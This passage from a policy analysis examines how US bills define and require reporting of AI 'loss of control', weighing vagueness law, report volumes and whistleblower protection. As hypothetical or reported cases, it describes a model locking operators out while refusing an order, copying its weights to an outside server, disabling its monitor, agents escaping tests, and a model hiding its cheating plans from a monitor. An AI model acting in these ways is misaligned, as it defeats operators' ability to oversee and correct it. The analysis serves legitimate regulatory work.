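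Some refusals are dangerous, however. Operators at an electricity company might order a model to cut power to one district to save the rest of the grid. If the model refuses because a hospital would go dark, and locks the operators out while it looks for another solution, the whole grid could fail. An exception for refusals should therefore apply only when people can still stop the model and carry out the order themselves. This exception would still wrongly exclude from the definition of loss of control a case where the operators had the controls but not enough time to use them.

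### What narrower wording leaves out

A drafter can narrow a loss-of-control clause in several ways, but each leaves out some events that matter. The table shows how five ways of narrowing it apply to four cases, assuming that all four would count as loss of control under the original clause and that only the break-in happens during a test.

| Added condition | Stop delayed by 40 seconds | Model copies its weights to an outside server; engineers delete the copy in five minutes | Agents leave a test and break into another company | Agent disables its monitor; nobody notices for three days |
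|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is injured | No report | No report | No report | No report |
| "Materially increased catastrophic risk" | No report | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Nothing during a test counts | Report | Report | No report | Report |
| Model keeps acting for ten minutes after a stop command | No report | No report | Only if someone tries to stop it | No report |
| Closed list of contacts with outside systems | No report | Report | Report | No report |

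An injury requirement is the clearest of the five, because people rarely disagree about whether a wrist is broken, but it excludes every serious case in the table.

The FRONTIER Act applies its risk qualifier only to deception. The qualifier makes a clause narrower but also vaguer. If Congress extended the qualifier to loss of control, a developer would no longer have to report a delayed stop, but the developer could also avoid reporting a real escape by estimating the risk as low.

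The case for exempting tests is stronger. Safety researchers sometimes order a model to resist shutdown so they can study how it does so, and the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act could require a report each time the model succeeds. But a blanket exception would also exempt break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Congress could instead exempt a test only as long as all its effects stay inside the test environment. That would still exempt a model's takeover of a simulated power station, but the developer's own risk assessments should cover such a result.

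The effect of a persistence requirement depends on when the clock starts. If a stop command starts the clock, the requirement can't cover an agent nobody has noticed, like those that approached real people for up to three days in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A better rule would start the clock when the model first exceeds its authorization, which should appear in the developer's logs.

The closed list has the fewest errors in these cases. It omits only the disabled monitor, which a drafter could add.

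### The constitutional test for vague laws

In the United States, a law can be unconstitutionally vague. The due process clauses of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments require a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids and to be precise enough to prevent officials from enforcing it arbitrarily. Courts apply this test more strictly to some laws than to others.

For business regulation, the leading case is *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). An Illinois village required shops to have a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called Flipside sued before the village had enforced the rule against it, and lost in the Supreme Court.

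The Court explained that it tolerates more vagueness in economic rules, because businesses can study the law in advance and may be able to ask officials what it means. It also tolerates more vagueness in laws with civil rather than criminal penalties, and in laws that punish only people who act knowingly. It is stricter when a law might discourage free speech. Unless protected rights such as speech are at stake, a business that sues before the law is enforced has to show that it is vague in all its applications.

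The FRONTIER Act's reporting clause would probably pass this test. It applies to companies that can afford to train frontier models and should be able to afford lawyers, and the penalty is civil. The 72-hour deadline starts only when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Some cases are clear on any reading, such as a model that has copied itself to servers that nobody can reach or shut down. The bill's weak points are its penalty of up to $1 million a day and the lack of a procedure for asking the Commerce Department whether an event counts.

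NetChoice, a technology industry group, told legislators that standards such as "reasonably foreseeable" in another AI law, Connecticut's SB 5, were unconstitutionally vague. Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The same argument would apply better to "foreseeable and material risk", a phrase in the state definitions of catastrophic risk, than to loss of control. It is weak against both, because courts have long applied reasonable foreseeability in ordinary negligence cases.

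Other industry critics have said little about the loss-of-control wording. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice said the audit and data-sharing provisions in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned more generally that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", Broadband Breakfast reported.

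No civil-liberties organization appears to have prominently objected to a loss-of-control clause. One could reasonably object on privacy grounds, since the record of an agent's escape may include its user's private conversations. Requiring developers to remove personal details from reports would address most of this objection, though investigators might sometimes need those details to work out who gave the agent its instructions.

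### Why vagueness matters more when prison is possible

The Supreme Court struck down part of a criminal law for vagueness in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The law set a minimum of 15 years in prison for people who illegally possessed a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offenses. One clause classed a felony as violent if it "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply it, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate how risky that was, and decide whether the risk was serious enough. The Court found that the clause gave them too little guidance on how to estimate the risk or how much risk was enough.

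The Court did not question laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. Endangerment offenses like Pennsylvania's are therefore less open to a vagueness challenge, because a jury judges the risk from a particular fire or pier.

The last part of the loss-of-control definition in S. 2938 shares some of the weakness of the clause in *Johnson*. It covers unpredictable behavior that is "harmful to humanity" without specifying how unpredictable or harmful the behavior must be. This causes little trouble in a research program, but copying it into a criminal law would invite a vagueness challenge.

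The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalty is for willfully violating an emergency order, or getting someone else to violate one, so nobody can go to prison for misreading "loss of control". By the time of a violation, the Secretary of Commerce has served the developer with a document that names the models, lists the restrictions and sets a timeline for compliance.

Such an order could still be unclear about which later models it covers. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, it includes any later model that the developer trains "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs. If 8% of a new model's training data came from the suspended one, an engineer would have to guess whether that was substantial, and the maximum sentence is 10 years. The word "willfully" should protect an engineer who honestly believed that 8% was allowed. The Secretary could also prevent the problem by putting a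 percentage in the order.

Arbitrary enforcement is a bigger concern under the AI Kill Switch Act. Its definition covers a system that pursues a goal nobody intended, and most companies with a widely used AI product will have had such an incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order some of these companies to shut down a system and leave others alone. The bill requires the remedy to be proportionate, which limits how severe an order can be but not who receives it. Congress could reduce this discretion by requiring a finding of probable serious harm before any order.

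### Missing evaluation methods

Even clear wording is of limited use if nobody knows how to test for what it describes. Khan (2026) makes this criticism in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. She was commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published on June 2, 2026, which called for companies to evaluate their models for loss of control, among other risks. Khan points out that no agreed methods exist for these evaluations, and that under OpenAI's proposal a government center would develop them later, together with the companies it would be measuring.

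Her criticism applies more to planning than to reporting. A developer needs an evaluation method to estimate how likely a model is to escape, but not to see that the model has logged in to another company's server.

Khan thinks the definition of an incident determines whether a reporting system records real events or "collapses into noise or nothing". She believes an AI reporting rule needs a defined threshold, a deadline, a named recipient and confidentiality rules. For loss of control, the FRONTIER Act has no defined threshold, but it sets a 72-hour deadline, names a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security as the recipient, and restricts access to the reports.

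The lack of methods also affects emergency orders under the bill. A final order must include a technical assessment that applies the Secretary's published methods for assessing the danger, but if there are none, the bill requires no technical assessment. This gives the Secretary the most discretion where the science is weakest. Congress could require every final order to include an assessment that states its uncertainties. A provisional order would restrict the model for up to 45 days while the assessment is done, but a new kind of danger might take longer to assess.

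Khan also identifies a gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot observe what happens to the copies, so they have few incidents to report. A literal reading of "loss of control" could instead make every open release reportable, because the developer can no longer stop or modify the copies. Congress could exclude deliberate releases, but that might also exempt a released copy that later escaped from the person running it.

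### Whether an agency should write the definition

A regulator could define loss of control after consulting engineers and revise the definition as models change, but the FRONTIER Act does not clearly provide for this. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Under Secretary would have "narrow" power to make rules and would have to issue three sets within 180 days. These would cover safety frameworks, the licensing of outside verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework are significant, but not the definition of loss of control.

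The Under Secretary might be able to define loss of control indirectly. The rules on safety frameworks must address how large developers identify critical safety incidents, and they could include criteria for loss of control. But they would not bind smaller frontier developers, who also have to report. A company could also argue that Congress never gave the Under Secretary power to define the term. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress would therefore do better to grant the power expressly.

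Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, opposes writing detailed technical standards into the statute because they would soon become outdated. He praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving technical judgments to licensed verifiers. His argument is good when applied to how strong a company's safeguards should be, but weaker when applied to what the company must report. Only the largest developers need a licensed verifier, and each chooses its own. If two verifiers defined loss of control differently, one company might report an escape while another did not report an identical one.

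Agency rulemaking also has drawbacks. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whichever company has the most technical knowledge. Public consultation reduces that influence but takes time, as the long delay to the federal cyber rule shows. Even if Congress wrote a list of events that the agency could amend, developers would not have to report dangerous behavior missing from the list until the agency added it.

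Congress could make such changes while the sponsors rewrite the bill. If it does not pass before the current session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Floods of reports and discouraged testing

A broad clause could produce more reports than officials can read. Suppose five developers each run a million agent tasks a day, and their agents briefly ignore a stop command in one task out of 10,000. If all of these count as loss of control, the Commerce Department would receive 500 reports a day. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review each one. At two hours per report, the reviews would take 125 people working eight-hour days.

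If only one in 100 of these failures lasts more than ten minutes, a persistence requirement would leave five reports a day, which two people could handle. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said of the earlier draft that without federal workers to pursue it, "it's just words on paper", according to the Washington Examiner. Narrower wording reduces the number of workers needed, but some would still be necessary.

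A reporting duty can also make the most careful company look the worst. Two developers might each carry out 10,000 runs with models that break out of their test environments once in every 1,000 runs. The developer that checks every run will find about ten breakouts, while the one that checks only 500 will probably find none. The FRONTIER Act adds to this problem because its reporting period starts only when a developer has learned enough to believe that an incident occurred.

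Congress could reduce the incentive by requiring each report to state how many runs the developer checked, so that officials can compare rates. It would also have to require a minimum level of monitoring, because a company that finds nothing files no report. An exception for contained tests would also help, since developers could then study breakouts in a sealed environment without reporting each one.

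The most worrying practical objection is that reporting could lead developers to train models whose misbehavior is harder to detect. A developer that wants fewer incidents can penalize a model in training whenever a monitor catches it trying to escape. The model may learn to stop trying or to try only in ways the monitor misses, and the number of reports falls either way. OpenAI researchers found a similar effect in 2025 when they penalized a model for writing out its plans to cheat on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning.

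This objection to reporting is not decisive, because developers already have commercial reasons to train away embarrassing behavior. It does mean that officials should not treat a falling number of reports as proof of safety. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary require additional information in incident reports. This could usefully include whether the developer trained the model against the behavior it had detected, and whether it then checked the result with a monitor it had not used in training.

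### Protecting people who report promptly

Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would encourage companies to report doubtful cases by limiting how the government can use their reports against them. But if the protection is too broad, a reckless company could report an escape within hours and make it harder for the government to punish the recklessness that led to it. Congress could bar officials from using the report itself as evidence but let them use whatever they find independently. It could also withdraw the protection if the company knew about the danger and ignored it.

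OpenAI's June blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harms. In comments to the Federal Trade Commission on deceptive AI practices, NetChoice asked for objective standards and for safe harbors that protect good-faith safety measures. If Congress adopted a similar safe harbor for incident reports, it would have to define "good faith", and that term could be as vague as "loss of control".

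Reporting could also be voluntary. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Vague wording does little harm here because companies face no penalty for misreading it. But they have the least reason to report their most embarrassing incidents, which are often the ones a regulator most needs to know about.

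Employees can report what their companies leave out. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* is only partly right in criticizing the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations, because any member of the public can submit a confidential report of a critical safety incident. However, the Under Secretary must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, and the bill does not protect employees from being fired for submitting one. Congress could add that protection for anyone who reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so that employees could report it without being certain what "loss of control" means.
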